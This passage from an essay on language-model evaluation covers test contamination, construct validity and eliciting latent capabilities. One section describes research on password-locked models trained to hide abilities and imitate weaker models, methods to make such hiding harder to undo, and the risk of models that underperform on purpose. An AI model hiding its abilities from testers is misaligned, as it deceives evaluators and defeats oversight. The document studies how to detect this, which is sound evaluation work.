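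Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each. Given 80% of each problem, it correctly completed the text of 65.8% and answered 63.8% correctly. Given 40%, it completed 39.2% and answered 41.2%. The two rates are close, so the model was probably answering the problems it could reconstruct. It may have remembered the answers or solved the problems after completing them. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training text included worked solutions, because the responses contained coherent reasoning and even valid Python code that nobody had run.

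The model reportedly also did well on the newer problems, so it does more than recite. Its MATH-500 score therefore reflects both skill and memory, in unknown proportions. A model that fails to complete the questions may still have trained on a paraphrase or translation of them.

Contamination doesn't always raise a score. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program that searches the test questions for short word sequences from each mid-training document, then extends any match in both directions to measure how much of the question the document contains. They compared two mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens, one with the contaminated documents and one without. Removing the documents lowered the scores on several tests, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. But the program had found all of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the mid-training data, and the model did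 better on GSM8K after the removal. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to a difference in format between the leaked text and the test.

The team had also removed over 60,000 of DROP's training examples, from which a model could have learned to do the task properly, so even the lower reading scores aren't pure evidence of memorisation.

### New numbers in old problems

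A more direct check is to test the model on new problems of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this with GSM1k, a private set of problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models did about as well on both sets.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, instead turned 100 existing GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 versions of each. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the 50 new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. They suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesised that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data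 and can't do genuine logical reasoning.

They also pointed to the variation between sets. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, but chance could account for this. With 100 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 independent sets would differ by about 18 points. The expected difference is smaller here because every set contains the same easy and hard templates, but 12 points is not surprising.

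*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical analysis that allows some templates to be harder than others. The change from original to altered problems was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20. The paper also found that the altered problems contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. After correction for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of those eight models.

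The drop disappeared for one of the eight, phi-2, when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that weak arithmetic explains the drop better than memorised solutions do. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drop in two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, except patterns learned from the training data.

100 templates are too few to detect a drop of 3 or 4 points reliably, so a model could have a real drop without a significant result. Nearly all the models in the original study also changed in the same direction. But they all took the same 100 original problems, so if those happen to have easy numbers, every model would score slightly higher on them. The evidence for memorisation is therefore strong for a few models but weak for language models in general.

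Olmo 3 32B seems to show a much larger effect, with 80.6% on GSM8K and 61.2% on GSM-Symbolic. However, GSM-Symbolic also comes in two harder versions, P1 and P2, which add one and two clauses to each problem. Ettinger and colleagues average over three subsets, presumably the basic version and these two. Mirzadeh and colleagues give separate scores for Gemma 2 27B, a post-trained model:

| Problems | Score |
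|---|---|
| 100 originals | 92.0 |
| New names and numbers | 88.3 |
| One extra clause (P1) | 80.7 |
| Two extra clauses (P2) | 63.4 |

The average of the last three is 77.5, 14.5 points below the originals. New names and numbers account for only 3.7 of those points. If the proportion were the same for Olmo, about 5 of its 19 points would come from new names and numbers and the other 14 from harder problems. This is a rough estimate, because Olmo is a different model and its GSM8K score covers more than the 100 problems the templates were made from.

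Differences between models in the size of the gap are more informative. Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B both score about 81% on GSM8K, but Qwen loses 25 points on GSM-Symbolic and Llama loses 17. Equally good models should lose about the same amount on equally difficult problems, so Qwen's GSM8K score probably depends more on something specific to that test. The gap also varies with the strength of the model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists a drop from 86.3% on GSM8K to 68.6% on GSM-Symbolic for Nemotron 3 Nano (17.7 points), and from 57.1% to 25.8% for the weaker Falcon Mamba (31.3 points). A model that makes more mistakes per step should lose more when problems get longer, so a large gap is not in itself a sign of memorisation.

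Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a sentence to each problem that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. This lowered scores by up to 65%, even when the prompt included examples with similar distractions. The researchers suggest that the models had mostly trained on problems in which all the information matters. If so, learning to predict text would have taught the models to use every number in a problem, which gives the right answer on nearly all ordinary school problems.

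### Practice for the test

A model can also train on the type of question a test uses without seeing the test's questions. Of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training, about 14% were artificially generated questions and answers, 19% artificially generated mathematics, and 6% instructions with responses. Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rewrite discussions from academic Reddit forums as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. In a trial run, training with these questions raised the score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by 3 points compared with web text alone.

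Another part of the data was questions about Wikipedia passages, written to rules based on the instructions that the creators of reading tests had given their annotators. The gains came mainly on the reading tests DROP, SQuAD and CoQA. This may help explain why Olmo beats Qwen so clearly when the models write their own answers about a text, but not when the same questions are multiple-choice.

The team took the largest block of mathematical text from the previous Olmo model's training data. That model's developers had generated the text to improve general mathematical skill, as measured by GSM8K. Training on 5 billion tokens of it, mixed with an equal amount of web text, raised the GSM8K score by 38.2 points and the score on MATH, which has harder competition problems, by 10.4. The gains on both tests suggest that the model learned some mathematics, but the larger gain on GSM8K suggests that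 it also learned a good deal about the kind of problem in that test.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It makes comparisons unfair when one developer has done more of it than another, though they don't consider it cheating. To correct for it, they fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant examples before testing. Newer models had done better on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with the same amount of compute, but this advantage largely disappeared after the correction. Smaller models also began to score above chance, so some apparent thresholds for an ability had reflected when a model learned to handle the test.

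A drawback of this correction is that fine-tuning may teach the weaker models some of the subject as well as the format. The result also describes what the models can do after the same fine-tuning, not what the base models could do before it.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar correction using reinforcement learning on the test questions, without a separate set of training examples. Before the correction, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. Afterward, the gap almost vanished, though one version that had been trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also the model that could recite much of MATH-500, so on contaminated tests the extra training may have helped it retrieve answers as well as use the right format.

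Some benchmark builders check for the effect of practice. *How2Everything* (2026) describes a test in which models write instructions for everyday procedures. Its developers gave the same later training to Olmo 3 checkpoints from different points in pre-training, and the gains depended on how far pre-training had progressed. Learning the format couldn't alone explain this, because weak checkpoints should then have gained about as much as strong ones.

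### Shortcuts and lucky guesses

The answer choices in a multiple-choice test can reveal which one is correct. Lee and colleagues note that several studies have found that models do misleadingly well when part or all of the question is missing. For example, Llama 3.2 1B did so on HellaSwag without the beginnings of the passages.

But success without the question isn't always a cheap trick. One of Lee and colleagues' examples asks how ice changes the shape of rocks, and these are the options:

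- It dissolves the rocks by pooling on surfaces.
- It breaks the rocks by expanding in openings.
- It smooths the rocks by colliding with them.
- It moves the rocks by pressing on them.

Someone who sees only the options can guess that "it" is probably water or ice, remember that water expands when it freezes, and choose the second option. Doing so requires some of the knowledge that the question tests. A model's score without the question therefore measures how well it can pick the answer from the options alone, but doesn't show whether it used knowledge or some feature of the wording. The cloze formulation at least prevents the model from comparing the options with one another.

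Luck matters more when the model has several attempts. Sixteen random picks among four options include the right one 99% of the time. A model with the relevant knowledge can't do much better than that, so at least one correct answer in 16 attempts is almost no evidence of knowledge.

Questions that aren't multiple choice may still have few plausible answers. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999. A uniform guess would be right one time in a thousand, but models guess some numbers more often than others. Suppose the answer to a problem is 2, and a model that can't solve it writes 2 in 5% of its attempts. It then has a 56% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. Pass@k with a large k counts this as a solved problem.

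Even a single attempt can succeed by accident. When Wu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete problems from AIME 2025, it reached the right answer to one of them through faulty reasoning. Because the test has 30 problems, that one answer added 3.3 percentage points to the model's score.

Testers can use questions whose answers are hard to guess by luck. Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, including a five-step expression whose answer is 8586.00036544592. Testers can also read the reasoning in a sample of the correct responses. When a model gets repeated attempts at a question, they could also give it the same number of attempts with an essential number removed from the question, and count how often it still gives the original answer.

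### A fact in one direction

A model may have learned something, but in a much narrower form than its answer suggests. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then gave the models the description and asked for the name. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

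The same thing happens with real people. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually failed when asked to name her son. Berglund and colleagues found that it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models could reverse the fact when it was in the prompt, so their difficulty was in retrieving the stored fact in reverse rather than in the logic.

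Next-token prediction is a plausible cause of this, because a sentence that begins with the name trains the model to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. Experiments with other kinds of training support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps using the text on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got 0%.

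In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction but trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that more web text alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare in even the largest collections. A rare fact may appear in only one order. Mid-training data that turns encyclopedia articles into questions and answers probably helps, because it can state the same fact in both orders.

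More recent work finds a similar narrowness between types of question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed a model through training and tested each fact in six ways. Once the model had shown that it knew a fact in one type of question, one might expect it to give the same fact in any other type it could already handle. These are the percentages of facts that appeared when expected:

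| Type of question | Facts that appeared by the expected point |
|---|---|
| Complete a sentence | 31.9 |
| Choose the option that is not correct | 41.9 |
| Fill in a blank | 47.4 |
| Answer an open question | 49.7 |
| Say whether a statement is true | 65.3 |
| Choose the correct option | 72.3 |

Some of the difference arises because picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it. But the low figures mean that a model that answers one type of question correctly often gets another type wrong, even when both test the same fact. One correct completion is therefore not enough to show that the model knows who directed the film.

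### What a claim about a general ability needs

People usually run GSM8K as a proxy for whether a model can reason about quantities. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports a claim about what the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits like personality, which nobody can observe directly.

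A review involving 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions covered contested concepts such as "harmlessness". About 27% used at least some questions chosen for convenience, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

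Questions chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a math exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will do with awkward numbers.

They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but urge more caution in treating it as a test of logical reasoning. Its problems also require reading and arithmetic, so a model can answer wrongly because it fails at either. They recommend testing these skills separately, adding reworded problems, keeping some questions secret and classifying the mistakes that models make.

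Scores on related tests provide another check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two requirements from measurement theory. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Ettinger and colleagues' scores for two base models show how far this can fail in mathematics:

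| Test | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 56.2 | 64.6 |
| MATH | 56.7 | 40.2 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 40.7 | 40.3 |

We would conclude that Qwen is much better at mathematics if we looked only at MATH, and the opposite if we looked only at GSM-Symbolic. Qwen's lead on MATH may partly reflect contamination, since smaller Qwen2.5 models could recite many of the test's problems. The four tests also contain different kinds of problem, so "mathematical ability" may be too broad a name for what any one of them measures. Either way, the scores support narrower claims, for example that the two models are about equally good at school problems like those in GSM8K.

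Agreement between tests doesn't by itself show that the model has the ability. All the maths tests could have leaked into the same training collection, or they could all reward the same format, and format affected how Ettinger and colleagues' benchmarks ranked the models.

To make a convincing case that a model has a general ability, testers would first specify which changes to a problem the model should be able to handle. For school maths, these might include new names, larger numbers, extra steps and irrelevant details. They would then test the model on new problems from that whole range and report the score for each kind of change, since an overall average would hide the fact that a model fails whenever a problem contains an unnecessary number.

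### Memory and generalisation as matters of degree

One might object that the question wrongly treats memory and ability as alternatives. Anyone who can do long addition remembers that 7 + 6 is 13. A student who solves a new problem by recalling the method from a similar one is also using memory, but we'd still say that the student can solve it. Models do something comparable when they draw on documents that demonstrate a procedure. Many cases fall between reciting a solution and working one out from first principles, such as replacing the numbers in a remembered solution or combining two familiar methods.

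Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal, which excludes recitation but leaves open how novel the goal has to be. If novelty comes in degrees, it makes more sense to measure how quickly accuracy drops as problems become less similar to the training text. When the numbers in the 100 original problems are changed, accuracy would drop to nearly zero if the model had only memorised those problems, and would not drop at all if it had a perfectly reliable procedure.

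Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3% when the problems had new names and numbers, and to 63.4% when they had two extra clauses. Even a general procedure would lose some accuracy on longer problems, since each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If the basic problems take four steps and each clause adds one, a score of 88.3% implies about 97% accuracy per step, which would give 83% over six steps. The actual score was about 20 points lower. Either each added clause requires several steps, or the model's procedure becomes less reliable as problems get longer. We can't tell which from the scores, but they do rule out the possibility that the model had only memorised the original problems.

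I think the objection is right about ability and doesn't excuse a contaminated test.

To measure how performance falls as problems become less like the training text, testers need to know what that text contained, and for most models only the developer knows. If a problem was in the training text, testers can't tell from a correct answer whether the model reasoned or recited the solution.

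## If prompting fails, is the ability absent?

Wrong answers are ambiguous too. Suppose a base model answers only 4% of questions about capital cities correctly when the prompt contains only the question, because it usually continues with more questions. With five solved examples added to the prompt, it answers 70% correctly. Someone who tried only the bare question would conclude that the model had learned hardly any capitals. Whether that conclusion is false depends on what we mean by a capability.

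### What counts as a capability

If a capability is what a model can do with at least one prompt, the model in the example can name capitals. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) suggest that most researchers have a definition like this in mind.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) requires the prompt to be "reasonable", so it can't include a French–English dictionary if the task is to translate French words. Five examples about other countries are reasonable by this standard.

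Harding and Sharadin worry about a different problem, that a model can give right answers by coincidence. In one of their examples, a user tells a chat model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. Similarly, one could give a base model five solved sums that all come to 57, followed by "23 + 34 =". The model may well write 57, but only because it is copying the earlier answers.

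They therefore count only the cases where the model is "trying" to add, meaning that adding is the best explanation of its output. The term doesn't imply that the model has intentions. A model can add if, under some conditions, it reliably gets the sum right in those cases. A tester can check for trying by changing the question. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding correctly will write 58, while a model that is copying will still write 57. If "+" becomes "plus", the answer should stay the same. The tester discards the outputs that fail such checks and scores the rest.

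This explains how a capability can stay constant while the score goes from 4% to 70%. Suppose the model names a city in response to only 6 of 100 bare questions, and 4 of those cities are right. That is 67% of its attempts, close to the 70% it scores with examples. However, six attempts are few, and the model may have answered only the easiest questions. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

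*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a capability as present only if the model's average performance over a range of prompts and questions is well above a baseline. The model in the example averages 37% if half of the prompts contain five examples, but about 7% if only one prompt in twenty does, and a tester who saw the lower score might well decide that the capability isn't there. The paper calls abilities that prompting can bring out "latent" and reserves "absent" for those that require training. The average helps predict what people will get from a model if they don't know the right prompt, but it is a poor guide to what the model learned from pre-training.

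### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished performance from competence, the underlying capacity. Firestone (*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, 2020) applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. Millière and Rathkopf (*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, 2024) define a model's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers often question whether a model's success reflects competence, but seldom whether its failure reflects a lack of it.

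On this account, the five examples in the capitals prompt only remove an obstacle, since the model could already recall the capitals. Millière and Rathkopf describe a real example. Researchers had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

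A required answer format can also be an obstacle, as Hu and Levy found with grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in false-belief tests, which ask what a character wrongly believes.

Some obstacles are internal to the model, and examples in the prompt may not remove them. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental network that can run its internal computation for more or fewer rounds before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks into jars and needs larger jars because something was too big, and the model has to fill in what that was. After a few rounds it ranks "jars" higher, and after more rounds it ranks the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher. They also mention small networks that learned a general procedure for a kind of addition while they still had memorised answers to particular sums. The memorised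 answers interfered with the procedure, so the networks did badly on new sums until further training removed those answers.

The obvious objection is that this makes claims about competence impossible to refute, because one can blame any failure on an obstacle. For example, models did well on analogy puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to draw analogies. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf would call the counting an obstacle only if the cause of the failure lies in parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes.

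Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether counting is the problem, but researchers can test this by giving the model the positions in the prompt or a tool to count them. If counting is the problem, the model should then solve the puzzles. If it still fails, its defenders need another explanation, and each explanation that fails in this way makes it more likely that the ability is missing.

### Methods that turn failures into successes

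Putting examples in the prompt is the easiest way to elicit an ability, and it nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions. Letting the model write out its reasoning can help even more on problems with several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced a way to do this through prompting. They gave the largest PaLM base model eight solved examples before each GSM8K problem. PaLM got 17.9% of the problems right when the examples contained only the answers, and 56.9% when they also contained the steps.

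Harding and Sharadin think solved examples make the model try the task, while written reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. This distinction isn't entirely clear for base models, since two tokens at the start of a response were enough to make Olmo 3 start writing out its reasoning.

Reasoning can also help models recall facts that can't be deduced, such as who somebody's mother was. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has stored from facts that it hasn't. In models trained to reason at length, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly, but only 5 to 15% of the facts they hadn't stored. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. The strongest models needed reasoning to recall 10 to 20% of facts. All these models had been post-trained, so a base model might benefit less,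 but the results are a reason not to treat a failed direct answer as a missing fact.

Another method is to sample many answers to the same question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three small post-trained models about 1,700 hard factual questions, such as who a person's spouse was or which company made a vehicle. With greedy decoding, the models got 21.2% right on average, but for 44.3% of the questions, at least one of 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses.

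Light fine-tuning goes further and changes the weights. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning usually left a model's underlying abilities in place and added a thin "wrapper" on top. An ability that seemed lost could return after a few more steps of training.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) asks how small the change can be. The researchers picked a few of a model's weights at random, trained only those, and measured what share of the possible improvement they got:

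(score with a few weights trained − base score) / (score with all weights trained − base score)

Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If a base model scores 20% and full fine-tuning raises that to 60%, recovering 50% of the improvement would give a score of 40%.

A hundred weights of 16 bits each take up 200 bytes, too little to store even a plain list of the world's capitals. The knowledge needed for such an improvement must have been in the rest of the network already. But part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the required form. In that case, the base score was low mostly because the answers were in the wrong form, and recovering half of the gap is less remarkable than it sounds.

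Even when fine-tuning brings out an ability, that is only indirect evidence that the base model had it. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned network as a new model because its weights are different. They accept that the original model probably had the ability if very little training brings it out, and suggest that the amount of training could measure how hard the ability was to elicit.

### Models with a hidden ability

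When elicitation fails on an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the method was too weak or the model lacks the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password.

For tasks that required a long answer, such as a program or a solution to a maths problem, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which uses four-option questions, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full written answer contains more information than a single letter. The correct letter provides at most 2 bits, while a 300-token solution may provide hundreds.

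Training on demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others as well, even when each subject had a different password. Demonstrations from one subject can hardly teach the facts of another, so this is good evidence that training unlocked abilities the model already had. But training worked much less well when the problems came from a subject that the researchers had never locked.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered a lot. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden level. More demonstrations didn't fix this. Someone testing a model for an ability that people lack would have only poor demonstrations, and could easily underestimate the model's ability.

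Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations as long as a program can recognise a good answer. It often recovered most of the ability, but only if the locked model already succeeded sometimes. On competition mathematics, the model that imitated Pythia-1B, a very weak model, produced so few correct solutions that there was little to reward.

Hiding an ability by fine-tuning may make it unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models that applied sequences of simple functions to four numbers. Models that were password-locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those locked afterwards, though still only a few. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the hiding harder to undo by also scrambling the model's internal activity when the password was missing. Prompting could still recover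 the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but for writing code only fine-tuning worked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that abilities may be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms on purpose than from a password-locked one.

### What a run of failures rules out

A single failure is very weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The model may have sampled an unlikely token, the question may be ambiguous, or the program that extracts the answer may have missed it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore looks for consistent failure across groups of similar questions before diagnosing a weakness.

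Repeated attempts at one question can put an upper bound on a model's success rate. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So if a model fails all n attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/n. This bound is about 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000.

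Such low rates can still matter if someone is able to make many attempts and recognise a correct answer:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 16 | In 256 | In 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 23% | 95% |

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will most likely fail 16 times in a row, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. For this reason, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes two thresholds for the success rate. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible, and above the higher one, the model solves the problem reliably. If all n attempts fail, the failures alone can place the problem below the lower threshold only if that threshold is above 3/n. For a threshold of one in a million, the tester needs three million attempts.

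The bound holds only for the prompt and decoding settings that produced the failures. With greedy decoding, a thousand attempts all give the same answer, so they count as one. Top-p sampling can have a similar effect. Suppose the model gives Sydney a probability of 65% and Canberra 30%, and the tester samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 60% of the probability. Sydney exceeds that share by itself, so the model will never answer Canberra.

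Testing a model once on each of many problems mainly gives evidence about its average success rate. If it fails one attempt at each of 300 problems, its average on such problems is probably below 1%, though the model might still solve one in a hundred of them every time. On a multiple-choice test, a model without the ability should still get some answers right by guessing, so the tester has to compare its score with chance rather than look for a first success.

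### Finding an ability or teaching it

A tester who keeps improving the prompt may put some of the ability into the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers often chose their "few-shot" prompts by trying several on a large set of labelled questions, so the choice relied on many more examples than the prompt contained.

Perez and colleagues measured how much this mattered for nine models, the largest of which was GPT-3. The models had to complete sentences stating 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. The researchers tried to choose the best prompt for each kind using only five labelled examples. In one method, they put four examples in the prompt, measured how well the model predicted the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn.

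The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3, the method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated what models can do with a few examples.

That objection is right about what a user with five examples can expect, but it is much weaker against the claim that the model has the ability. Choosing one of 12 prompts supplies at most 3.6 bits of information (log₂ 12), too little to encode the birthplaces of hundreds of people. A freely written prompt could contain much more, up to about 1,560 bits for a hundred tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, so a tester who keeps rewriting a long prompt after reading the test questions may well be putting some of the answers into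 the prompt.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits in a similar way for fine-tuning. They measure the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it, subtract the final model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

excess description length = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

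Suppose fine-tuning takes two models from 6 bits per answer to 1 bit. The first model reaches 3 bits after one example and 1 bit after two, so its total excess over the final 1 bit is 5 + 2 = 7 bits. The second improves slowly over 5,000 examples, with an average excess of 2 bits, so its total is 10,000 bits. The models score the same before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning seems to have brought out an ability the first model already had and taught the second a new one.

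*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example could often raise it to a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a model a comparable ability it lacked took orders of magnitude more information. Controlled experiments confirmed that the difference depended on what the model had learned beforehand.

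A fast improvement can still be misleading because, as Donoway and colleagues warn, early gains can come from learning the answer format. A model that answers a four-option question in full sentences has a high loss on the correct letter, and one example may be enough to teach it to answer with a letter. Its loss then falls quickly to 2 bits, the loss from guessing randomly among four letters. Only a further fall below 2 bits would show that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

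The measure is also more convincing for knowledge than for simple rules, because 20 bits are too few to convey a dictionary but easily enough to convey "answer with the opposite". If one example gets a model to follow a short rule it has never followed before, it is partly a matter of definition whether the example taught the rule or selected it from the rules the model could already represent.

### Facts that the model never writes

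Gekhman and colleagues looked for knowledge in the model's internal activity, whereas the methods above all rely on answers the model produces, in some cases after further training. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one plausible wrong answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activity inside the network and estimates whether an answer is right. They trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have learned these answers from its own training.

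One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
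| BMW engines | No | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer scores higher in three pairs when answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, in five when the model is asked about each answer, and in all eight when the probe is used. On average over the three models, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which did comparatively well when asked whether an answer was true.

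For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct, so Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list themselves. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one. Some of these cases may be due to chance, because a random ranking would also sometimes put the correct answer first, especially if the model had given only a few different wrong answers.

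Still, the consistent advantage across all 12 combinations of model and type of fact is hard to explain by luck. Picking the answer the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7% when the list held just the model's own samples, but would have raised it to 32.0% with the correct answer added. Most of the possible gain was lost because the model almost never generated the answers that the probe would have scored highest.

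Whether such a model "can" answer the question again depends on the definition. Greenblatt and colleagues would say it lacks the capability unless some reasonable prompt gets it to write the answer. On the competence account, it may have learned the fact but be unable to retrieve it. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question and didn't let the models reason at length, so another prompt might have recovered some of these facts. All three models were post-trained, and the size of the gap in base models is unknown.

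### What evidence of absence would look like

Failure is stronger evidence that an ability is absent when the test would have been more likely to detect it if present. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. If the elicitation method finds such abilities 90% of the time, a failure makes absence ten times as likely as presence, but if it finds them only half the time, a failure makes absence only twice as likely. Testers can use password-locked models to estimate this detection rate, though the estimate may be too high for abilities that nobody has hidden artificially.

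To test the claim that a base model can't translate Welsh, a tester could start by comparing the probabilities of right and wrong English translations after a Welsh word, which demands little else of the model. If the right translations do no better than chance across several prompts, that is stronger evidence for the claim than a failure to write a translation. The tester could then use a probe to look for knowledge that the output probabilities don't reveal. The tester should also try the procedure on French, which the model has presumably learned. If it finds no ability there either, something is wrong with the procedure.

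Another check is to fine-tune the model on 50 Welsh words with their translations, then test it on unrelated Welsh words. The 50 pairs don't contain the meanings of the other words, so a large improvement would mean that the model had already learned them. No improvement would be evidence that it hadn't, especially if fine-tuning on 50 French words improved its performance on other French words. This works well for facts and vocabulary, but not for a skill such as addition, because the examples can teach the model a procedure that applies to new sums.

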